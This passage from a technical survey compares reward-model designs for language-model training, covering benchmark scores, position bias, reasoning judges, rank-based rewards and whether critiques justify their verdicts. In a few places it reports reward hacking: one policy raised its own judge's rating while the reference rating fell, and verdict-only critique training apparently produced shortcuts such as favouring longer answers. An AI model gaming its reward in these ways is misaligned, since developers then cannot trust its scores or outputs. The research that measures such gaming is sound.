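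The one-token model beats the Bradley-Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench without writing a critique. However, the team chose a principle for each test category, and some principles gave the model information that its baseline lacked. On RM-Bench's Safety prompts, the principle was "safety compliance" where the right answer is a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" where the right answer is to help, which practically gives away the right answer. With "accuracy of information" as the principle for every prompt, the model's Safety score drops from 96.9 to 92.2, close to the Bradley-Terry model's 91.4.

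The choice of "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's logic puzzles also looks odd. It has no obvious connection with logic, and the team may have chosen it simply because it scored well. For the knowledge questions they used "accuracy". Changing that to "accuracy of information", which means nearly the same, lowers the score on those questions from 74.0 to 70.1, a difference of six pairs. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, and differences of a few points on it can evidently come from wording alone.

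The run with one principle for every test item is a fairer measure. It beats the Bradley-Terry model by 3.4 points on RM-Bench, which is about the largest gap chance could plausibly produce, and by 2.0 points on JudgeBench, a difference of seven pairs that chance could easily produce. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the one-token model leads by only 1.1 points on each benchmark, even with a principle for each category.

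On RM-Bench's Hard split, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, the Bradley-Terry model scores 64.2 and the one-token model with a single test principle scores 79.6, a difference too large for chance. The one-token model scores lower on Easy (85.3 against 89.2) and only slightly higher on Normal (84.3 against 82.0). ArmoRM differed from its Bradley-Terry predecessor in much the same way. Asking only about accuracy seems to stop the model from rewarding length and formatting, without making it much better at finding errors.

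These principles came from people or from the team's choices for each test. Principles that a model writes for itself can lower its score. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a 4B judge scored 56.5 on five RewardBench 2 categories without written principles and 51.3 with its own. On the original RewardBench, its score fell from 78.7 to 71.7, almost entirely because of one category, apparently Safety.

### What the reasoning adds

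The reasoning model gains a further 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 5.1 on JudgeBench, though both gains are close to what chance could produce. On RM-Bench, Math rises from 81.9 to 92.0 and Code from 70.4 to 77.0, while Chat falls from 85.3 to 80.4. On JudgeBench, logic puzzles account for 11 of the 18 extra pairs judged correctly, and knowledge questions for only one. Writing had also helped PPE's prompted judges most on mathematics.

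The base model could also explain some of this, because Qwen3-32B, unlike Llama 3.3 70B, was already trained to reason about mathematics and code. The reasoning model was also trained by reinforcement learning for three passes through the data, while the one-token model had one pass of ordinary training. Nobody has reported a one-token model built on Qwen3-32B with the same principles, which would isolate the effect of writing.

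The order reverses on PrincipleBench, the team's own benchmark. It has 487 pairs of answers in which all three annotators agreed that one answer meets a stated principle and the other doesn't. The seven principles include clarity, relevance and avoiding repetition.

| | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|
| One-token principle model | 91.6 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 89.5 |
| Reasoning principle model | 83.8 |
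| HelpSteer3 critique model (49B) | 82.1 |
| RM-R1, from a reasoning model (32B) | 73.9 |
| RewardAnything (8B) | 73.5 |

The one-token model leads the reasoning model by 7.8 points, or 38 pairs, which is too many to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to solve problems give too much weight to correctness, even when the question is about something else. The results by category mostly support this. The reasoning model trails by 15 points on relevance and 18 on repetition, though also by 5 on accuracy. It leads only on whether the answer is in the right language, where it makes no mistakes. Using the probability of "Yes" as the score may also contribute to the gap. After a page of reasoning that ends in "yes", that probability will be close to 1 for both a good answer and a barely adequate one, so the score may not separate them.

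PrincipleBench is a weaker test of following principles than its name suggests. The Bradley-Terry model is not given the principle but still ranks 89.5% of the pairs correctly, ten fewer pairs than the one-token model. So in most pairs, the answer that meets the principle must also be the better one overall. The pairs also come from HelpSteer3's validation set, so models trained on HelpSteer3, unlike RM-R1 and RewardAnything, learned from the same pool of annotators.

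### Position bias and the two-order rule

Another reason for low critique-model scores on JudgeBench and PrincipleBench is the way these benchmarks count. A pairwise model reads every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and gets the point only if it picks the right answer both times. Wang and colleagues broke this down for RewardAnything-8B, a critique model that judges by principles a user supplies:

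| JudgeBench result for RewardAnything-8B | Accuracy | Pairs (of 350) |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the better answer comes first | 77.1 | 270 |
| Right when the better answer comes second | 65.1 | 228 |
| Right in both orders | 62.6 | 219 |

The model therefore picks the first answer in both orders on 51 pairs and the second answer in both orders on 9. On those 60 pairs, 17% of the total, its verdict depends only on the order of the answers.

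Requiring a correct verdict in both orders makes critique models hard to compare with scalar ones. A pairwise model that guesses at random in each order passes 25% of the time. A scalar model gives each answer the same score in either order, so random scores pass 50% of the time. If conflicting verdicts earn half a point, as a tie does, random guessing scores 50% for both kinds of model. RewardAnything then scores 71.1 and the Bradley-Terry model 68.9, the reverse of their ranking under the original rule.

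The bias is still a defect, because it will affect the choices of a system that reads each pair only once. Both principle models avoid it by scoring one answer at a time, so their lead over pairwise critique models on JudgeBench comes partly from pointwise scoring. The same rule may also explain some of RM-R1's drop from 83.9 on RM-Bench to 66.0 on JudgeBench.

### Time costs and policy training

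Reasoning is slow. Jiao and colleagues timed several models on two H100 graphics cards:

| | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|
| InternLM2 reward model, scalar (7B) | 0.015 |
| INF-ORM, scalar (70B) | 0.25 |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 5.1 |
| RM-R1 (32B) | 10.3 |
| Branch-and-rethink (8B) | 9.5 |
| Branch-and-rethink (14B) | 15.9 |

The 14B branch-and-rethink model takes about 64 times as long as INF-ORM, even though INF-ORM has five times as many parameters. In the RLBFF study, the one-token model takes less than 0.1 seconds per task, while the reasoning models take more than 10 seconds. The gap in training compute is smaller, with 24 node-hours for the one-token model and 512 for the reasoning model. Zhilin Wang considered only scalar models fast enough for common use in reinforcement learning. Jiao and colleagues reply that the wait matters less when judging and policy updates run in parallel, and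 that a less accurate reward can do more damage than a slow one.

NVIDIA did use the slow model for policy training. The team trained Qwen3-32B on HelpSteer3 prompts, with the reasoning model judging each answer on the principle attached to its prompt. A second run used the Bradley-Terry model as the reward. Language models graded the results:

| | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
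| Qwen3-32B before training | 44.0 | 67.6 | 9.38 |
| Trained with the Bradley-Terry model | 47.5 | 67.4 | 9.45 |
| Trained with the reasoning principle model | 55.6 | 70.3 | 9.50 |

The 8-point lead on Arena Hard v2 is well outside the error bars of about 1.5 points. But the two rewards differ in their base model, in whether they have a principle and in whether they reason, so the lead can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The training run with the reasoning model took 864 node-hours.

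The one-token model was used to train a different policy, Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores rose from 5.7 to 11.9 on Arena Hard v2, from 52.5 to 59.2 on WildBench and from 8.29 to 9.17 on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower final scores to the missing reasoning step, but this policy started much lower than Qwen3-32B and gained more on WildBench and MT-Bench. The one-token reward, which takes less compute, may have worked as well, but testing this would require training the same policy with both rewards.

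### Standings in 2026

The *Skill-RM* study, from June 2026, gives the broadest recent set of scores on the three benchmarks. These are some of its results:

| | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM, agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Bradley-Terry (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
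| Skywork-Reward-V2, Bradley-Terry (Qwen3 8B) | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| RRM (32B) | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| INF-ORM, scalar (70B) | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1, from a reasoning model (32B) | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |

Skill-RM gives a general language model, without further training, a folder of principles, checklists and checking tools, and the model opens the ones it needs for each judgment. This raises the average for Qwen3.5-27B from 83.9 to 86.2, while pasting the material into the prompt lowers it to 81.0. Skill-RM is the best critique system in the table, and the best scalar model, the 8B Skywork model, averages 85.6 in one pass. The 0.6-point gap between them could be due to chance.

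Qwen3.5-27B also beats RM-R1 and RRM on all three benchmarks with only a prompt. Much of the progress in critique models since 2025 therefore seems to come from better general models rather than from training specifically to judge.

Skill-RM scores higher on JudgeBench with a larger Qwen model (85.2), as does OpenRS (93.1), a system with its own customised evaluation set-up. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, also lists a higher RM-Bench score, 96, for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained on 40 million pairs. Zhilin Wang had questioned that model's JudgeBench result.

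Scores from different papers can also differ widely. RM-R1's JudgeBench score is 66.0 in the RLBFF study and 56.1 here, a difference of about 35 pairs. The ranking of models can change completely on another test. IF-RewardBench ranks answers by how well they follow instructions, and a model's score is its correlation with the labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 0.13 and RM-R1 gets 0.05, compared with 0.41 for Qwen3.5-27B as a prompted judge and 0.52 for Skill-RM.

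The *Skill-RM* table includes no attribute regression models, and none has published scores near the top. ArmoRM scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2, more than 18 points below the best result in the table, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 69.5 on RM-Bench, 23 points below the best. Both models date from June 2024, and their age explains much of the gap. INF-ORM, a single-score model from later that year, is also 8 to 17 points behind the leaders on these benchmarks.

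## 2025 to 2026: tests of what accuracy leaves out

Training a policy with every candidate reward model takes far more compute than running a benchmark, so developers usually pick the candidate that ranks the most pairs correctly. That makes sense only if more accurate reward models also produce better policies, and the evidence for this has been mixed since 2024.

Frick and colleagues tested whether RewardBench scores predict policy quality in the study that introduced PPE. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with nine reward models, including ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting policies. Among these strong reward models, a higher RewardBench score tended to go with a worse policy. However, with nine models, a correlation has to exceed 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the scores were too close together for their order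 to mean much. The result suggests that RewardBench couldn't identify the best of the leading models, but it is weak evidence that higher accuracy makes policies worse.

RM-Bench did better in its developers' own check. Liu and colleagues took reward models from an earlier open project, along with the policy that project had trained with each one. Policy performance correlated at 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with RewardBench scores. With so few models, both correlations could be due to chance, and the reward models were all of the Bradley-Terry type.

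Malik and colleagues found that how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results depends on how developers use the reward model. The reward models in this study were also mostly Bradley-Terry models. Their scores closely tracked results in best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, reward models with low scores trained poor policies, but above a certain level a higher score made little difference. It mattered more that the reward model and the policy came from related base models. The difference between the two uses makes sense because best-of-N selection is more like a benchmark, with the reward model ranking answers from a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates, and those answers may look nothing like the benchmark's. Even in best-of-N selection, where scores and results correlate closely, gains can differ in size. CLoud led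 its baseline by about 5 points on RewardBench but by less than 2 in best-of-16 selection.

For a more recent comparison in *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from several sources, including the attribute regression model ArmoRM and their own critique model, RightDiff. The policy scores below are win rates, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

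| Source of the preferences | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Policy on Arena-Hard | Policy on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, attributes (8B) | 90.4 | 67.7 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| RightDiff, critique (8B) | 86.1 | 76.1 | 56.4 | 42.5 |
| RightDiff, critique (4B) | 84.8 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 41.6 |
| RubricRM, critique (8B) | 82.7 | 70.0 | 52.9 | 41.3 |
| No further training | – | – | 51.3 | 36.2 |

ArmoRM has the highest RewardBench score of the four reward models, but the policy trained with it is the weakest and does no better on Arena-Hard than the untrained model. The four reward models rank in the same order on both policy tests as on RM-Bench, but four models are too few to establish a correlation, and chance could explain most of the gaps between adjacent models. ArmoRM is also much older than the others and has a different base model and training data. Critiques aren't necessary for a good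 result here, since a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry model from the Skywork series, which writes no critiques, scored 55.1 and 41.5 on the two tests, close to the policy trained with RightDiff.

### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Reasoning that makes a judge more accurate might also make it more useful for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give only the letter of the better answer. Both kinds are language models that read two answers together, so the study doesn't cover Bradley-Terry or attribute regression models, although a judge that writes a single letter uses about as much computation as a scalar model.

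Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32B model on 21,000 pairs of short stories from Reddit, with readers' votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used this model as the reference for the rest of the study, where it labelled about 22,000 more pairs to train ten smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Five judges gave only an answer and learned by imitating the labels. The other five were reasoning judges and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference on new pairs more often than the answer-only judge did.

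The team then used the judges to train policies. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the trainer dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. The policy learned from the remaining pairs to make the preferred story more likely and the other less likely. The reference then compared stories from many stages of training, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A policy with a 100-point lead wins 64% of comparisons. The table gives the difference between the policies' highest ratings, which is positive where the judge that only answers trained the better policy.

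| Policy | Judge | Difference in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. Averaged over all eight, its policy led by 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. The settings aren't independent, because four of them use the same two 4B judges. Each policy comes from a single training run, so the intervals reflect only the choice of comparisons, not variation between training runs.

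The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier, less accurate version trained the better policy. Late in training, one policy learned to raise its rating from its own reasoning judge in ways that didn't raise its rating from the reference. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501.

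An accurate judge can do this if its few errors are on the pairs that affect the policy most. A reversed label trains the policy in the wrong direction, and some pairs have a much larger effect than others, but accuracy counts every error equally. Accuracy is also measured on stories that people wrote, while the policy learns from the judge's errors on the policy's own stories. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

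The reference itself may account for much of the result. It gives its verdicts without reasoning, and it learned by imitation, just like the judges that only answer. It may therefore share preferences with them that have little to do with good writing. As a check, the team had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best stages of the policies in two settings, with 40 prompts in each:

| Judge and policy | Expected wins, from the reference's ratings | Wins according to Qwen3-235B |
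|---|---|---|
| 4B judges, 4B policy | 69% | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| 14B judges, 4B policy | 82% | 25 of 40 (63%) |

The expected wins follow from the Elo differences of 135 and 269. In Qwen3-235B's comparisons, the advantage was much smaller, and there was none with the 4B judges. Forty comparisons give a rough estimate, but chance is unlikely to explain how far both results fall below the expected wins. Another reason for doubt is that, with the 4B judge that only answers, 94% of the policy's stories at its highest-rated stage opened with the same line.

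The study is therefore good evidence that agreement with a reference on fixed pairs doesn't predict how that same reference will rate the trained policy. It is much weaker evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods and a second judge didn't confirm the advantage.

### Turning a ranking into a reward

Those policies learned directly from verdicts on pairs. Most reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a critique model that compares two answers doesn't produce one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that the usual way of getting this number wastes much of what the critique model knows. (RRC stands for ranking-based reward construction.)

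They trained a Bradley-Terry model and a pairwise critique model from the same Llama base models on HelpSteer3's 40,500 preferences. This is a closer match than in RLBFF's policy training, where the rewards differed in base model as well as design, though the critique model also learned from the annotators' written feedback. With a 3B base, the critique model was clearly more accurate at ranking pairs on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. NVIDIA had found the reverse on RM-Bench when it trained both kinds from Llama 3.3 70B on the same dataset, so the critique model's lead may depend on the size of the base model or on how the model learns to write critiques.

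In reinforcement learning, most of the lead disappeared. The usual method shows the critique model a new answer next to a reference answer from the policy and takes the probability that it names the new answer as the reward. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B policies that reason before they answer, with 8B reward models:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
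| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Bradley-Terry score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Critique model, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| The same without a critique | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Critique model, wins against other answers | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Critique model, wins against fixed answers | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| The same with eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

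With probabilities as rewards, the policy trained with the critique model scores 2.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the one trained with the Bradley-Terry model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so chance could explain the difference. The critique model's policy scores slightly lower on WildBench and MATH.

Wang and colleagues blame the critique models' probabilities, which are close to 0 or 1 once a model has written its reasoning. In a critique model that scores one answer at a time, only 11.7% of the probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Such extreme probabilities may also have held back RLBFF's reasoning model.

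The loss of detail matters because of GRPO, the training method that DeepSeek also used, which compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. Take four answers of steadily rising quality, with invented probabilities of beating the reference answer:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating the reference | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
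| Training signal from probabilities | −1.01 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Wins against the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Training signal from wins | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

With probabilities, the policy learns almost nothing about the difference between the best answer and the second best. Worse, if all four answers beat the reference with probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, the training signals become −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. A difference of 0.02, which may be noise, then has as much influence as a real difference in quality.

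The remedy is to use the critique model only for comparisons and to count wins. In one version, the model compares all eight of the policy's answers to a prompt with each other, which takes 28 comparisons. The verdicts can be circular, with answer 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1. The method then looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, weighting each verdict by how many repeated judgments support it. In the other version, the model compares each answer with the same eight answers from a fixed policy. This takes 64 comparisons, but the standard doesn't rise as the policy improves, so a given number of wins means the same thing throughout training.

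Counting wins raised all four scores, by up to 10 points on WildBench. More computation doesn't explain the gains. With 3B reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgments as the ranking method. On AlpacaEval 2, the probability method scored 32.8 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities. The two ways of counting wins scored 36.4 and 35.8.

The diagnosis, that saturated probabilities are the main problem, is less certain than the remedy. If it were right, a model that gives its verdict without a critique should do much better, because no critique has settled the verdict in advance. In the table, it does only slightly better on three tests and slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2. Saturation also cannot explain the results of Raychev and colleagues, whose policies learned from verdicts rather than probabilities. Wang and colleagues report no run with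 ranks from a Bradley-Terry model, an important control that would only require sorting the answers by score. Some of the gain may come from using ranks, whichever reward model supplies them. The study includes no attribute regression model.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Pairwise accuracy is measured only between answers to the same prompt, but some uses of a reward model compare answers across prompts. A developer filtering a large dataset might keep the 30% of answers with the highest scores, regardless of prompt. Suppose two answers to one prompt deserve ratings of 4 and 3 and get scores of 5 and 4, while two answers to another prompt deserve 2 and 1 and get 8 and 7. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but a developer who kept the two highest-scoring answers would keep the two worst.

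The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't penalise this, but regression on ratings does. If $e_j$ is the predicted rating minus the human rating for answer $j$ of $n$, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors for the prompt, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e_j^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(e_j-\bar e)^2}_{\text{differences within the prompt}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar e^{\,2}}_{\text{the prompt's average}} .$$

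In the example, both errors are 1 for the first prompt and 6 for the second. The within-prompt part is 0 for both prompts, but the part for the average is 1 for the first and 36 for the second.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested what the part of the loss for the average contributes. They trained small Qwen3 models on rated answers to 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, using either the whole loss or only the within-prompt part. Each model then selected the top 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts.

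| | 0.6B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, whole loss | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| Pairwise accuracy, within-prompt part alone | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Lead of the whole loss in the selected answers' helpfulness (0 to 4) | 0.095 | 0.118 |

The model with the higher pairwise accuracy selected worse answers at both sizes and with all five training seeds. Giving each prompt another prompt's average rating also made the selection worse, so the benefit comes from the correct averages, not just from the extra loss term.

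Another experiment compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same HelpSteer2 pairs and 1.7B base model. The answers the regression model selected had a mean helpfulness 0.18 higher than those the Bradley-Terry model selected, a difference well beyond what chance would explain. The regression used only the helpfulness rating, so the result is evidence for learning from ratings, whether or not a model predicts several attributes.

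Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each. They used only the helpfulness prediction from the attribute regression models. Selecting answers at random gives a mean helpfulness of 2.83, and selecting them by the human ratings gives 3.73. The figures below are calculated from the gaps that the paper reports.

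| | Mean helpfulness of selected answers | After removing each prompt's average score |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, attributes | 3.33 | 3.20 |
| DPA, attributes | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| URM, attributes | 3.28 | 3.13 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Bradley-Terry (Qwen3) | 3.27 | 2.94 |
| Skywork-Reward, Bradley-Terry (Llama 3.1) | 3.24 | 2.97 |
| Tulu 3 reward model, Bradley-Terry | 3.20 | 3.05 |

All three attribute models selected better answers than all three Bradley-Terry models, even though the newer Skywork models beat ArmoRM on most pairwise benchmarks. The lead is small, and ArmoRM and DPA had trained on HelpSteer ratings. But the result is consistent with the theory and the matched experiment, and few other recent tests favour attribute regression.

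Bradley-Terry scores are more comparable across prompts than their training requires. For the last column, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve other answers to each prompt and subtracted their average score. This should have improved the selection if the differences between prompts were arbitrary, but it made the selection worse for every model, most of all for the two Skywork models. The models have apparently learned something about the quality of answers in general.

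The judges in the study, including two Claude models, gave ratings without writing critiques, so it remains unknown how well critique models compare answers across prompts. It is also unclear how much the difference matters in practice. In a preliminary test, data selected with the original scores worked no better for fine-tuning a model than data selected after the subtraction.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

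A right verdict can come with a wrong critique, as in RM-R1's judgment about sickle-cell disease. The critique can even be wrong about the point that decides the comparison. Take a question whose answer is 50 × 4.18 × 12 = 2,508. Answer A gets this right, and answer B gives 3,009.6. A critique might state that B calculates the result correctly but is less detailed, and therefore prefer A. Pairwise accuracy counts this as a full success. (Both remarks about B come from the instructions for the checking model in *EnGRICH*, as examples of what a critique can get wrong or leave out.)

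RightDiff reduces the reward for such critiques. The model first lists the differences between two answers, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion and gives a verdict. During reinforcement learning, another model compares the differences and criteria with a reference list of evidence. The reward is the share of the reference evidence that the critique covers, or zero if the verdict is wrong.

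Chen and colleagues tested the result on HelpSteer3 pairs where the annotators agreed. A language model had turned the annotators' comments into lists of reasons.

| | Accuracy | Reference reasons found | Correct verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| RightDiff's reward | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

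Rewarding only the verdicts barely changed accuracy but doubled the rate of unsupported correct verdicts. We would expect this if the model had found shortcuts, such as preferring the longer answer.

The shortcuts seem to lower accuracy on harder pairs. The 8B model scored 85.4 on RewardBench and 71.8 on RM-Bench when rewarded only for its verdicts, and 86.1 and 76.1 with RightDiff's reward. The 0.7-point gap on RewardBench could be due to chance, but the 4.3-point gap on RM-Bench, where style and content often favor different responses, probably isn't.

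Part of RightDiff's advantage in finding reasons comes from the way Chen and colleagues measure it. The model was trained to reproduce evidence lists written by one Qwen model, so it has learned what such lists usually contain. The test then compares its lists with ones that another Qwen model drew up from human comments. The doubling under verdict-only training is more reliable evidence, because that version started from the same point and was not rewarded for matching the lists.

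*EnGRICH* also found that checking critiques during training helps. Its helper model learns from 12,000 human critiques to write up to five points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique with two matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 0.57. It would have scored 0.67 if it had omitted the point it got wrong. The judge receives this score in addition to its reward for a correct verdict.

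GPT-5.5 then compared the critiques that accompanied correct verdicts with human critiques of the same HelpSteer3 pairs. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, 17.1% of these critiques agreed with at most half of the human's core arguments, compared with 25.8% when the reward did not include the critique score. Mean accuracy over seven benchmarks was 70.3 with the critique score and 68.2 without it.

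Agreement with human critiques rose from 15.0 to 19.4, which is still low on a scale from 0 to 100 that counts both missed and added points. The critiques may still miss much of what people notice, but people also write down only some of their reasons. In both this test and RightDiff's, a critique gets no credit for finding a real error that the annotator didn't mention.

Sounder critiques may also train better policies. The *EnGRICH* team trained Qwen3-4B with several judges, all based on Gemma 3 12B:

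| Judge | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

The gains over the verdict-only judge are 2 to 3 points each. Chance could explain the gain on any one test, though all three tests show one. EnGRICH's judge was also more accurate than the verdict-only judge, by 2.9 points over the seven benchmarks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better verdicts. Sound critiques are also useful for revising answers, because unlike a scalar score, they can show what to change. Two other language models improved answers more when they revised them with EnGRICH's critiques than with those of the judges it was compared with.

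### Right totals from wrong attribute scores

These checks apply only to models that write, but an attribute regression model can be right for the wrong reasons too. Take the two answers about boiling water on Everest again, with new invented ratings and HelpSteer2's weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, correct explanation | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6.07 |
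| Answer B, wrong explanation | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 5.48 |

A correctly receives the higher total score, so a benchmark counts this as a success. But B receives the higher correctness rating, even though its explanation is wrong. A developer who used that rating to remove false answers from a dataset would discard A instead of B.

Something like this probably happens in practice. On RM-Bench's mathematics and code, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's correctness ratings for right and wrong answers overlap heavily, but its total score still ranks about 60% of the pairs correctly. Researchers could use HelpSteer2's human ratings to run a test like RightDiff's on attribute models, one attribute at a time.

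MRMBench (2025) tests whether a simple classifier can read each of six qualities, harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes, from a reward model's internal representation of an answer. This works for single-score models as well, since it needs no separate attribute outputs. Reward models often captured some of the qualities well and others poorly, which the paper argues is a reason to train on several objectives. It also found that models with higher MRMBench scores trained better policies.

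A successful classifier shows only that the information is in the network. The final layer may still not use it, just as ArmoRM's gate put its largest weight on code complexity for a prompt about synonyms. MRMBench therefore adds a method for estimating which qualities a score depends on. Its developers report that the method also helps identify less trustworthy scores, and that using it improved the policies they trained.
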